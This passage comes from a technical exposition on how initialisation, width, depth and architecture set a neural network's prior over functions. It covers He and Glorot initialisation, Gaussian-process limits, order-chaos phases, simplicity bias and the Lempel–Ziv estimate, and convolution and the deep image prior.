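Suppose the only training example has x = 0 and label 1. Two functions fit it, "always 1" and "opposite". If we draw weights with a standard deviation of 3 until a draw fits, we get "always 1" nine times out of ten. Both functions fit the example equally well, so this preference comes entirely from the prior. In general, Bayes' rule gives probability zero to functions that don't fit the data, and gives each function f that does fit a probability of P(f) divided by the sum of the prior probabilities of all functions that fit. The odds between the remaining functions are therefore the same as in the prior.

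The distribution of initial weights is an assumption about which functions are more likely, made before any data arrive, even if the engineer picked a standard deviation of 3 out of habit. Uniformly distributed parameters still give a non-uniform distribution over functions. *Deep lifts* (2026) credits Valle Pérez and colleagues, and a 2019 paper by De Palma and others, with early evidence of this. Later sections discuss whether gradient descent follows this ranking of functions.

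### Weights that make training possible

In practice, engineers choose initial weights to keep signals from shrinking or growing too much as they pass through the network. If each layer halves a signal, 30 layers shrink it about a billionfold. The gradients used in training pass backwards through the same layers and can vanish or explode in the same way.

The usual remedy for ReLU networks comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. A unit in layer l computes a sum y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where n, the fan-in, is the number of incoming connections. If the weights are independent of each other and of the inputs, and average zero, then

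Var(y_l) = n Var(w) E[x²]

Each x is the output of a ReLU unit in the previous layer, max(0, y_(l−1)). The sums y_(l−1) are as often negative as positive, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, which halves the average square. So E[x²] = ½ Var(y_(l−1)), and

Var(y_l) = ½ n Var(w) × Var(y_(l−1))

The signal keeps its size if ½ n Var(w) = 1, so the weight variance is 2/n. Biases start at zero. The same calculation for the gradients gives a variance of 2 divided by the fan-out, the number of outgoing connections. He and colleagues show that either variance is enough in practice, because satisfying one condition also keeps the product for the other within reasonable limits.

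Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, had earlier studied activation functions such as tanh, which is almost a straight line near zero and so does not halve small signals. Keeping the size of the signals constant from layer to layer then requires a weight variance of 1/fan-in, while keeping the size of the gradients constant requires 1/fan-out. They proposed 2/(fan-in + fan-out) as a compromise. The common practice at the time gave a variance of only 1/(3 × fan-in). In their tanh networks, each layer stretched small changes by an average factor of about 0.5 with the old rule and 0.8 with the new one. Over five layers, these factors multiply to about 0.03 and 0.33.

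For the first layer of the Boolean network, with 7 inputs and 40 units, Glorot's rule gives a variance of 2/47, or 0.04, and He's gives 2/7, or 0.29. For the layer between its two sets of 40 units, Glorot's rule gives 0.025 and He's gives 0.05.

The factor of two matters in very deep networks. When Kaiming He and colleagues trained a 22-layer ReLU network from both starting points, their rule only made the error start to fall sooner. A 30-layer network trained under their rule but stalled completely under Glorot's. They also calculated that the older practice of giving all weights a standard deviation of 0.01 would make the gradients about 17,000 times smaller than their rule would across a ten-layer stretch of a well-known image network.

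A third scheme replaces independent weights with a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects an input vector without changing its length. A matrix of independent weights preserves length only on average, stretching some directions and shrinking others, and these distortions build up over many layers. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so it preserves length too. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks with no activation function and showed that learning time does not grow with depth when the starting weights are orthogonal, but does when they are drawn from a scaled bell curve.

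The derivations of all three schemes concern signals, slopes and learning speed, and none makes assumptions about which functions are likely to be correct. *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization* (2021) calls the original Glorot and He arguments heuristic and states their conditions exactly, but the conditions still concern only the variances of signals and slopes. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate lines of research, one treating initialisation as a prior over functions and the other as a way to keep training stable.

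In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number multiplies the output by that number and leaves its sign unchanged. If both rules draw weights from a normal distribution, Glorot weights are He weights times a positive factor in each layer. The two rules therefore give exactly the same prior over labels, although with 30 layers only He initialisation allows training.

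### Infinitely wide networks

Calculating P(f) by hand for a real network is infeasible, but it becomes much easier as the layers get wider. Radford Neal showed this in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer. The output is a sum of contributions from the hidden units, which are independent and individually small when the weights are random. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of this sum approaches a Gaussian as the number of units grows. The same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of inputs, so in the limit the random function comes from a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero everywhere, and its kernel K(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs at x and x′, determines everything else.

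The argument needs more care for networks with more layers, because a finite first layer makes the next layer only approximately Gaussian. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) handled this in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* by making the layers infinitely wide one after another. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved the result in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* for layers that all widen together, even at different rates. Their theorem covers any continuous activation function that grows no faster than linearly, including ReLU and tanh.

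Let each weight have variance σ_w²/n, where n is the layer's fan-in, and each bias variance σ_b². In this notation He's rule is σ_w² = 2, and Glorot's is σ_w² = 1 if all layers have the same width. For inputs with d coordinates, the kernel follows from

K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x′)/d

Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)]

where φ is the activation function, and u and v are bell-curve variables whose variances and covariance come from the previous layer's kernel. The calculation starts with the overlap between the two inputs and repeats the second line once for every hidden layer. Depth, activation function and two variances are enough to fix the whole prior.

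For ReLU with He weights and no biases, the average has an exact formula. If the correlation at one layer is cos θ, then at the next it is

[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π

Perpendicular inputs such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) start with θ at 90 degrees, so their correlation after one hidden layer is 1/π, or about 0.32. Applying the formula again gives 0.49 after the second layer and 0.60 after the third.

| Hidden layers | Correlation between the two outputs | Chance that both have the same sign |
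|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 84% |

The correlations rise because ReLU outputs are never negative. Two unrelated lists of non-negative numbers usually have a positive dot product, and the next layer applies the same random weights to both, so its outputs are correlated.

At initialisation, the network therefore tends to give similar outputs for unrelated inputs, and this tendency gets stronger with depth. For example, after a noiseless observation of 1 at the input (1, 0), the Gaussian process predicts an output at the unrelated input (0, 1) of 0.32 with one hidden layer and 0.60 with three. This is a reasonable prior assumption if most of the variation in the data comes from a level shared by all outputs. It is a poor one if the outputs for unrelated inputs are independent, although more data can correct it.

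The same prior gives very similar inputs very similar outputs. If two inputs of equal length are one degree apart, their outputs after one hidden layer have a correlation of 0.99985 and typically differ by less than 2% of the output's standard deviation.

An infinitely wide network has infinitely many parameters, so any penalty per parameter would rule it out at once. Yet its prior is definite and often smooth, and one can calculate its predictions exactly. They are weighted sums of the training labels, like those of the smoothers that Curth and colleagues studied. Lee and colleagues computed them for handwritten digits and small photographs, treating the class labels as numbers to predict. They compared the results with fully connected networks trained by gradient descent, and tuned both methods on held-out data. These are the test accuracies for ReLU:

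| Dataset and number of training images | Trained finite network | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| MNIST, 10,000 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, 50,000 | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 32.3% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 45.5% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | 53.1% | 55.7% |

The Gaussian process matched or beat the trained networks without any gradient descent. Lee and colleagues also trained networks with five hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and kept the 180 that fitted every training image. Of these, the widest consistently generalised best. These results do not show that this prior is a good one for photographs, since the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues reached 86% on CIFAR-10. They also do not show that gradient descent on a wide network gives the same predictions as the Gaussian process. That depends on a related object, the neural tangent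 kernel, which a later section covers.

### Order and chaos

The size of the initial weights can change the prior much more with tanh than with ReLU. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, followed pairs of inputs through wide random tanh networks. They found that the size of the signal settles, often within four layers, at a value q* that depends on σ_w and σ_b. The correlation between two inputs takes longer to settle, typically about 20 layers.

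What happens to two nearby inputs depends on a single number,

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function and z is a standard bell-curve variable. On average, each layer multiplies the squared distance between two very close signals by χ₁. If χ₁ is 0.8, twenty layers reduce the squared distance to about 1% of its starting value. If χ₁ is 1.25, they would multiply it by 87, although the rule stops applying once the signals are no longer close. Networks with χ₁ below 1 are in the ordered phase, and networks with χ₁ above 1 are in the chaotic phase.

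Three cases are simple enough to calculate. With small biases and σ_w² = 0.5, the signals in a tanh network stay small, so tanh is nearly linear and χ₁ is about 0.5. Once the signal has settled, the gap between the correlation and 1 halves at every layer. With no biases and enormous weights, tanh outputs values close to −1 or 1, χ₁ is very large, and each layer changes a correlation of ρ to (2/π) arcsin ρ. ReLU with He weights lies exactly on the boundary, because its slope is 1 for half of its inputs and 0 for the rest, giving χ₁ = 2 × ½ = 1. The table shows how the correlation between two inputs changes through each network, starting just before the first activation function.

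| Hidden layers | Ordered tanh, from 0 | ReLU with He weights, from 0 | ReLU with He weights, from 0.99 | Chaotic tanh, from 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

A deep network in the ordered phase gives nearly the same output for every input, so its prior favours almost constant functions. Deep in the chaotic phase, even nearly identical inputs get nearly independent outputs. A training example then gives almost no information about its closest neighbours, and the prior is close to the uniform prior over all functions, under which learning is impossible.

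Poole and colleagues sent a circle of inputs through random networks and proved that, in the chaotic phase, the circle's curvature grows exponentially with depth but not with width. They rightly took this as evidence that deep networks can express complicated functions. But it also means that most random draws of the weights in this phase produce such functions, so the prior favours them. Someone who expects a simple pattern in the data would want the same capacity without that prior.

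ReLU networks don't have a chaotic phase of this kind. Lee and colleagues note that, for every choice of variances, the correlation between any two inputs approaches 1 as depth grows. The two phases of a ReLU network differ in signal size, which settles at a finite value in one phase and explodes or vanishes in the other. With He weights the correlation approaches 1 slowly, which is why it is still 0.87 after ten layers.

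According to Lee and colleagues, Samuel Schoenholz and others had found that networks train at much greater depths when their variances lie on the boundary between the phases. Away from the boundary, the kernel approaches its final, uninformative form exponentially fast, so after enough layers the network retains no usable information about the differences between inputs. The Gaussian processes were likewise most accurate near the boundary, and their accuracy fell towards chance away from it, more steeply in deeper models. Lee and colleagues attribute part of this decline to rounding, since a computer cannot represent differences in the kernel below a certain size.

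Glorot's rule also puts a tanh network on the boundary if its layers are equally wide and its biases are zero, because σ_w² is then 1 and the slope of tanh at zero is 1. Engineers who wanted only to keep signals from vanishing therefore also avoided the most extreme priors. The two aims are related because a network that erases the differences between its inputs is both hard to train and a poor prior assumption about the world.

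### Finite networks and badly chosen priors

Real networks have layers of finite width, so their priors are not exactly Gaussian. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a layer with Gaussian weights is exactly Gaussian at any width if we fix the kernel computed from the previous layer. In a finite network, that kernel changes from one random draw of the weights to the next, with a variance proportional to 1/width.

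We can calculate this effect at a single input for a ReLU network with He weights and no biases. Each hidden layer of n units multiplies the output's variance by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. The product of these factors has a standard deviation of 58% of its mean for three hidden layers of 50 units, and about 5% for three layers of 5,000 units. Each extra layer adds another random factor, so a deeper network must be wider to be equally close to the limit. The resulting prior is a mixture of bell curves of different widths. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) derives this form for deep ReLU networks. The mixture produces more outputs close to zero and more very large ones than a single bell curve of the same variance.

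Matthews and colleagues measured the distance between random finite networks and their limiting Gaussian processes, and found that it shrank with width and grew with depth. They then compared the predictions of the two on six small datasets, using networks with three hidden layers of 50 units. They sampled the networks' weights in proportion to how well those weights fitted the data and how probable they were under the prior, rather than training by gradient descent. On one dataset of 100 points, the sampling took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds.

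The two methods agreed closely on five of the six datasets, even at this modest width. On the other, which contained measurements of the drag on yacht hulls, the finite network predicted clearly better. That dataset also had the most input variables (six), so the agreement on the others may not carry over to larger problems. The finite network may have done better because the data can change its hidden features, whereas those of an infinitely wide network are fixed in advance.

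An exact prior can still fit the data badly. When Matthews and colleagues moved to larger datasets, they found that the priors of both the networks and the Gaussian processes often fitted so badly that the results were of no practical interest. They therefore chose σ_w², σ_b² and the noise level to maximise the marginal likelihood of the Gaussian process, and used the same values for the networks. Lee and colleagues suggest that the marginal likelihood could also guide the choice of activation function, because the kernel and its derivatives can be computed exactly. Tuning the prior in this way uses the training data, so the bounds of the previous section would not apply without a correction.

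Other work changes the shape of the weight distribution. If the weights have infinite variance, a few very large ones can dominate the sum however many units there are, so the central limit theorem no longer gives a Gaussian. *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) derives the non-Gaussian process that such networks approach and shows how to make predictions with it.

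Tuning the variances has a limited effect. In a wide, fully connected network with independent weights, the kernel depends on two inputs only through their lengths and the angle between them. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way does not change these, so no choice of σ_w and σ_b can make the network favour patterns among neighbouring pixels.

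## Whether random networks favour simple functions

A network's architecture and the spread of its initial weights determine its prior over functions. To see which functions this prior favours, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights 100 million times for the Boolean network with seven inputs and two hidden layers, and recorded the function that each draw gave. Some functions came up again and again, and all the common ones were simple. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, every draw would almost certainly have given a different function. Drawing the weights from other distributions made little difference.

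Valle Pérez and colleagues proposed that the probability of a function falls exponentially with its complexity:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's description length in bits. The constants a and b depend on the network and on how one estimates complexity, but not on the function. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

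### Why probable functions must be simple

The bound comes from a theorem about computers that run random programs. Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis adapted the theorem in 2018 to other systems that turn random inputs into outputs. A short program can describe the architecture and the rule for drawing the weights, go through every setting of the weights on a fine grid, count how often each function occurs, and list the functions from most to least probable. At most 1,024 functions can have a probability of 1/1,024 or more, so a 10-bit number is enough to pick any of them from the list. A function with probability P therefore has a description of about log₂(1/P) bits, plus the fixed length of the program. The program would be far too slow to run in practice, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time.

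This argument shows that a probable function must be simple, but leaves open whether a simple function must be probable and whether a network has any preference at all. Even a uniform prior satisfies the bound, since every function then has probability 2^(−128) and a description of about 128 bits. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) points out that the bound predicts the direction of any bias but doesn't explain why networks are biased. The paper adds that the only rigorous proof is for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large.

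Because nobody can compute K(f), Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it with a compression method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. They wrote each function as a string of 128 labels, one for each input in numerical order. The method reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, each of which is the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. The complexity is log₂ 128 = 7 times the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. (The two constant functions get a complexity of 7 by definition.)

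For example, the function that copies the last input gives the string 010101…. Its three words are 0, 1 and the rest of the string, which only repeats what came before, so its complexity is 3 × 7 = 21. The highest complexity that Mingard and colleagues observed among 100 million random strings of this length was 179.

The Lempel–Ziv estimate can assign different complexities to functions that a random network must produce with equal probability. The function that copies the second-to-last input gives 00110011…, which has four words and a complexity of 28. The function that copies the last input has a different complexity, but the two must be equally probable because a network with independently drawn weights treats all its inputs alike. The estimate also exaggerates high complexities, and would rate the digits of π as complex although a short program can compute them. The bound is therefore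 useful only for systems whose outputs are not mostly pseudorandom. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that neural networks meet this condition, and they found no function with both high probability and high complexity.

### Why a mild preference is not enough

A prior can favour simple functions enormously and still produce almost nothing but complex ones. There are 2^K strings of K bits, so the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Suppose that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), where α sets the strength of the preference. All the functions of complexity K together then have a probability proportional to

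2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

If α is below 1, this total grows exponentially with K. The table shows this for an ideal complexity measure, with 2^K functions at each K from 0 to 127.

| α | Probability of the simplest function divided by that of a most complex one | Share of random draws in the lower half of the complexity range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 × 10^(−20) |
| 0.5 | 1 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^(−10) |
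| 0.9 | 3 × 10^34 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 2 × 10^38 | 50% |

With α = 0.5, the simplest function is ten billion billion times as likely as any one of the most complex functions, but there are so many complex functions that only about one draw in four billion falls in the lower half of the complexity range. At α = 1, the exponential fall in each function's probability cancels the exponential growth in the number of functions, so every level of complexity is equally likely.

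Training data do not make up for the weaker preference. Suppose the target function has a complexity of 20 and the learner sees 64 of its labels. An unrelated function matches all 64 by chance with probability 2^(−64). With α = 1, the target is about 140 billion times as probable as all such chance matches combined, but with α = 0.5 the chance matches are together about 2,500 times as probable as the target. A learner that sampled functions from the α = 0.5 prior until one fitted the data would nearly always end up with one that predicts the remaining labels no better than guessing.

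Real ReLU networks seem to be close to α = 1. Mingard and colleagues found that the frequencies in their samples closely follow Zipf's law, which gives the function of rank r a probability of 1/(128 ln 2 × r). The most common function has a probability of about 1%, and each doubling of the rank covers the same total probability, 1/128. If complexity is close to the logarithm of rank, this is the flat distribution in the last row of the table. But a sample of 100 million draws gives little information about functions with probabilities below 10^(−8). If Zipf's law holds for all ranks, those functions account for more than four fifths of the total probability, so the claim about the whole prior relies on extrapolation.

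### Changing only the spread of the weights

The early evidence came from ReLU networks, which prefer simple functions however large their initial weights are. Researchers therefore could not weaken the preference to see whether prediction got worse, and some other property of the networks might have been responsible for their success. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the 2025 version of their earlier preprint, Mingard, Rees and colleagues used tanh networks instead, because large initial weights push these into the chaotic phase, where the preference is weaker.

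Their main network had seven binary inputs, ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units and one output, with 15,121 parameters in total. They varied σ_w from 1 to 8. They describe σ_w as the standard deviation of the weights, but their results fit the previous section's definition, in which the weight variance is σ_w²/n. Without the division by n, a network with 40-unit layers would already be deep in the chaotic phase at a σ_w of 1.

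For each value, they drew the weights 100 million times and estimated P(K), the probability that a random network computes a function of complexity K. At σ_w = 1, P(K) was nearly flat, as for ReLU. At σ_w = 8, most draws gave complex functions. Even then, Mingard and colleagues estimate that each of the simplest functions had about 10^25 times the average probability of a function. But that average is only 3 × 10^(−39), so a constant function would turn up once in about 30 trillion draws.

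They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. For each target function, they trained from 1,000 random initialisations, stopping each run as soon as the network fitted every training label. On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 8 predicted much worse than the one with σ_w = 1, although both had the same architecture and number of parameters. The most common function after training was typically simpler than the target at σ_w = 1 and more complex than the target at σ_w = 8.

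The advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both networks predicted poorly. The learner that picks uniformly among all fitting functions stayed at chance throughout. By the no-free-lunch theorems, the biased networks can do no better than chance on average over all targets, so they must do worse than chance on some targets to offset their success on simple ones. The shortfall on each target can be very small, because under an ideal measure of complexity half of all functions have the highest possible value.

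A further experiment separated the effect of the size of the function class from the effect of the learner's preference within it. Mingard and colleagues trained on 100 of the 128 inputs, which left 28 labels unknown and so 2^28 functions that fit the data, few enough to list in full. They discarded every function above a complexity limit and gradually raised the limit. For the uniform learner, error grew roughly linearly with the limit. Classical theory predicts this, because each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of allowed functions and adds ln 2/100, or 0.7 percentage points, to the bound on test error. For the network with σ_w = 1, raising the limit beyond the target's complexity hardly changed the error. Although more complex functions were allowed, in 10,000 samples training never found one with a complexity above about 70, whereas at σ_w = 8 it never found one below about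 70.

This is strong evidence against the parameter count as an explanation, since the same 15,121 parameters gave both good and bad predictions. It is weaker evidence that description length is what matters, because larger weights also affect how training proceeds, which a later section covers. Mingard and colleagues partly address this by predicting the complexity of the trained networks without any training. They multiplied P(K) by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples, taking ε from the functions with the lowest error at each K. The predictions matched the trained networks well for several targets and training-set sizes. A later section covers whether gradient descent really samples from the prior.

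A second confounding factor, which is harder to remove, is that a larger σ_w makes functions more erratic as well as harder to compress. A theory that networks favour smooth functions would therefore make the same prediction.

### What mathematicians can prove

Mingard and colleagues (2019) give an exact result for the simplest network, a perceptron. This is a single unit, here without a bias term, that takes n bits as input and outputs 1 if their weighted sum is positive. Let T be the number of the 2^n possible inputs for which the perceptron outputs 1. If the distribution of the weights stays the same when any weight changes sign, then T is equally likely to take each value from 0 to 2^n − 1.

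The proof first draws the sizes of the weights, then their signs. For two inputs and weights of size 1 and 2, the possible signs give the following results.

| Weights | Inputs labelled 1 | T |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −2 | none | 0 |
| 1, −2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| −1, 2 | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 |
| 1, 2 | (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 3 |

Each of the four equally likely choices of signs gives a different T. Mingard and colleagues prove that the same happens for any number of inputs and any sizes (apart from exact ties, which have probability zero).

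With seven inputs, each value of T has a probability of 1/128. Only one function has T = 0, so its probability is 1/128. Seven functions have T = 1, so they average 1/896 each. Far more functions have a mid-range T, so each of those is much less likely. The perceptron therefore favours functions that give most inputs the same label. Such functions also have short formulas, because a formula can list the exceptions. Mingard and colleagues prove that fewer than 2nT logical connectives are always enough.

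They also prove that, for infinitely wide networks, each additional ReLU layer strengthens the preference for lopsided functions, whatever the inputs. This agrees with the previous section's calculation that a deeper ReLU network is more likely to give two unrelated inputs the same label.

Lopsidedness is a crude measure of simplicity. The string 010101… and a random string with 64 ones have the same T, so the theorem does not distinguish between them. In samples from the perceptron, the most common functions with T = 64 were the seven that copy a single input. This suggests a further preference for simple functions, but it is an empirical result, not a theorem. The preference was weaker when the weights were drawn from a uniform distribution than when they were drawn from a bell curve.

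According to Mingard and colleagues, Giacomo De Palma, Bobak Kiani and Seth Lloyd proved that wide networks with random weights compute functions that are on average much less sensitive than random functions, meaning that small changes to the input alter the label less often. Mingard and colleagues also show that this kind of preference can disappear, because the prior of a tanh network becomes exactly uniform if its width, depth and weight scale all go to infinity. These proofs establish that random networks can favour lopsided and insensitive functions, but none of them establishes that P(f) is close to 2^(−K(f)) for a network of realistic size.

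### Other measures and larger problems

The main contrast also appears with other measures of complexity. Mingard and colleagues recalculated P(K) using the length of the shortest simple logical formula and using entropy, which measures only how evenly a function divides the inputs between 0 and 1. In each case, the network with σ_w = 8 was much closer to uniform sampling than the one with σ_w = 1. Entropy cannot fully explain the results, however, because test error still rose with Lempel–Ziv complexity when Valle Pérez and colleagues used only target functions with exactly as many ones as zeros, which all have the same entropy.

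However, individual functions can be exceptions to this pattern. With five inputs, the string 0011 repeated eight times represents the function that returns the fourth input, and 1001 repeated eight times represents the function that returns 1 when the last two inputs are equal. Both strings have a Lempel–Ziv complexity of 20. A network with σ_w = 1 learned the first function well from 16 examples but had trouble with the second, which never appeared in 100 million random draws. The network did worse than chance on parity, which depends on whether the number of ones in the input is even or odd. It learned both the second function and parity when it had seven inputs and was trained on 100 of the 128 labels.

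Mingard and colleagues knew of such simple but improbable functions, and the bound allows them. They argue that these functions have little total probability, because they come from simple settings of the weights, and most settings are not simple. But sensitivity orders these three examples correctly and Lempel–Ziv complexity does not, so in these cases at least, the network's bias is better described as favouring insensitive functions than compressible ones. Changing one randomly chosen input changes the label a fifth of the time for the copying function, two fifths of the time for the equality function, and every time for parity. For a random function, it does so half the time.

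Experiments on photographs and handwritten digits support the same conclusion, but less directly. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose with σ_w and, in the chaotic phase, with depth. When they replaced 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels with random ones, the gap between networks with small and large σ_w narrowed, as it had for complex Boolean targets.

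Compressing a function defined on all possible images was not feasible, so the image experiments measured complexity by the critical sample ratio. This is the share of images for which some other image in a small box around the original gets a different label. Random networks with a larger σ_w had higher ratios. But this ratio measures sensitivity, so the experiments can't separate simplicity from smoothness. The networks were also small and fully connected. The results make it plausible that the same principle applies to larger problems, but nobody has measured P(f) for a modern image classifier or language model.

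### Simple in which language?

The most basic objection is that "simple" may just mean whatever a network prefers. Given any prior P, we can design a code that gives each function f a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. P(f) is then about 2^(−length) for every function, so the prior perfectly favours functions that are simple under this code. In the previous section, a single unit gave each constant function a probability of 3/8 and each of the other two functions 1/8. A suitable code uses two bits for each constant function and three bits for each of the others. The chaotic network with σ_w = 8 also has such a code, as does a learner that always guesses parity. The claim that a learner favours simple functions is therefore empty unless the description language is chosen independently of the learner.

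The usual defence is that the choice of language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. That constant is negligible for very long strings, but a Boolean function with seven inputs has only 128 labels. A language with a special one-bit command for one irregular function shortens that function's description by more than 100 bits, which is nearly the whole range. Mingard and colleagues report an argument by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg that the choice of language becomes irrelevant only with unlimited data. He argues that the case for preferring simplicity then reduces to assuming that the patterns in the data are computable, which in his view undermines it as a justification of Occam's razor.

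*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) lists the work of Mingard and colleagues among recent attempts to use Solomonoff's theory to understand deep learning. It also explains why no computable learner can have the theory's universal prior. For any computable method that predicts each next digit of a binary sequence, we can write a program that runs the method at every step and then outputs a digit to which the method gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the method never learns to predict it. Hilary Putnam first used an argument of this kind in 1963. The argument applies to any neural network on a computer, so a network's prior must be a restrictive assumption that helps with some patterns and fails on others.

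The experimental finding holds despite these objections. Lempel and Ziv published their method decades before these experiments and did not design it to match the priors of neural networks, so the common functions could have turned out to be incompressible, but they were not. Using the same measure for both values of σ_w also makes the comparison between them meaningful, even though each network has its own perfect code.

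But the objections do rule out the idea that networks predict well because simplicity is a general guide to truth. A bias towards simple functions helps only if real data happen to be simple in a similar language. Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST images vary in only about 15 effective dimensions and CIFAR-10 images in about 35, far fewer than their 784 and 3,072 pixel values. These estimates describe the images, not their labels. Lotfi and colleagues compressed CIFAR-10's training labels to less than half the length of a plain list. But their code was itself a neural network, so the result shows that the labels are simple in a network's language, which is what good prediction requires, but not that they are simple in any independent sense.

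## What architectural choices assume

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves a fully connected network's prior unchanged, so a network that favours patterns among neighbouring pixels needs a different architecture. That architecture can impose a hard constraint, which gives some functions a prior probability of zero, or a soft preference, which only makes them improbable. Enough data can overcome a soft preference but not a hard constraint, because Bayes' rule multiplies a function's prior probability by how well it fits the data, and the result is always zero if the prior is zero.

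### Convolution as a hard constraint

Convolution is the standard hard constraint for images. A convolutional layer moves small filters across the image, and at each position a filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a layer has 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels and produces 16 outputs at every pixel, or 16,384 in total. The table compares this layer with a fully connected layer and with a locally connected one, in which every output has its own small filter.

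| Layer with 16,384 outputs | Weights per output | Parameters, including biases |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3,072 | 50,348,032 |
| Locally connected | 27 | 458,752 |
| Convolutional | 27, the same at every position | 448 |

Locality is the assumption that each output needs only the pixels in a small patch, so the other 3,045 weights are fixed at zero. Weight sharing is the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. It makes the layer translation-equivariant, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. For example, a filter that subtracts each number from its right-hand neighbour turns the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0 into 0, 5, 0, −5, 0. Moving the two fives one place to the right gives 0, 0, 5, 0, −5. Whatever its shared weights are, the layer cannot respond to an edge on the left of the image and ignore the same edge on the right.

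These constraints apply to individual layers, and a whole network is less restricted. Two consecutive 3 × 3 layers cover a 5 × 5 patch, and fully connected layers at the end can combine information from the whole image. But the constraint can still hurt performance. *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* (Finzi, Benton and Wilson, 2021) cites earlier work in which convolutional networks were extremely poor at reporting where something was in an image. Supplying each pixel's coordinates as extra inputs remedied this.

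Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, removed the assumptions one at a time to find out which matters more. His deep network had eight convolutional layers and his shallow network had one, and both ended with two fully connected layers. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 400 passes through the training data.

| Wiring | Deep: parameters | Deep: accuracy | Shallow: parameters | Shallow: accuracy |
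|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 1.45 million | 88.8% | 138 million | 84.1% |
| Locally connected | 3.42 million | 86.1% | 147 million | 81.5% |
| Fully connected | 256 million | 64.8% | 256 million | 72.8% |

In the deep network, removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and removing locality as well lowered it by another 21. The fully connected version had the lowest accuracy, even though it can express everything the other two can. Neyshabur concludes that locality is the main benefit of convolution. But he did not test weight sharing without locality, so the experiment does not show how much weight sharing could help on its own.

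### An untrained network as a model of images

A convolutional network can favour natural-looking images before it has learned from any. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) used a network with about two million parameters that turns a fixed block of random noise z into an image f_θ(z). They trained it from random weights by gradient descent to minimise ‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖², where x₀ is a damaged image and the only image used in training.

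A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has about 786,000 values, few enough for such a network to eventually reproduce the damage along with the picture, but it reproduces the damage slowly. The error fell much faster for a photograph, with or without added noise, than for the same photograph with its pixels shuffled or for pure noise. Stopping early therefore gives an image with most of the picture and little of the noise. With one heavily compressed cartoon, the result was good after 2,400 steps, but by 50,000 steps the network had reproduced the compression faults too.

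On nine noisy colour photographs, the method scored 30.4 decibels, or 31.0 when Ulyanov and colleagues averaged two runs. Two established methods that also need no training scored 30.3 and 31.4. An increase of ten decibels means a tenth of the mean squared error. For fourfold image enlargement, the untrained network scored 29.9 on one standard test set, compared with 28.4 for ordinary interpolation and 32.1 for a network trained on a large collection of images. Its gain over interpolation was about two fifths of the trained network's.

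Convolution is not the only reason for this. *Deep Decoder* (2018) describes an untrained network without convolutions that did as well as the deep image prior at enlarging images and slightly worse at filling in missing parts. Ulyanov's network also contains upsampling steps, which tend to make neighbouring pixels similar whatever the weights. The method also has to be stopped early, so it depends on the path gradient descent takes as well as on the architecture.

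### Softening the constraint

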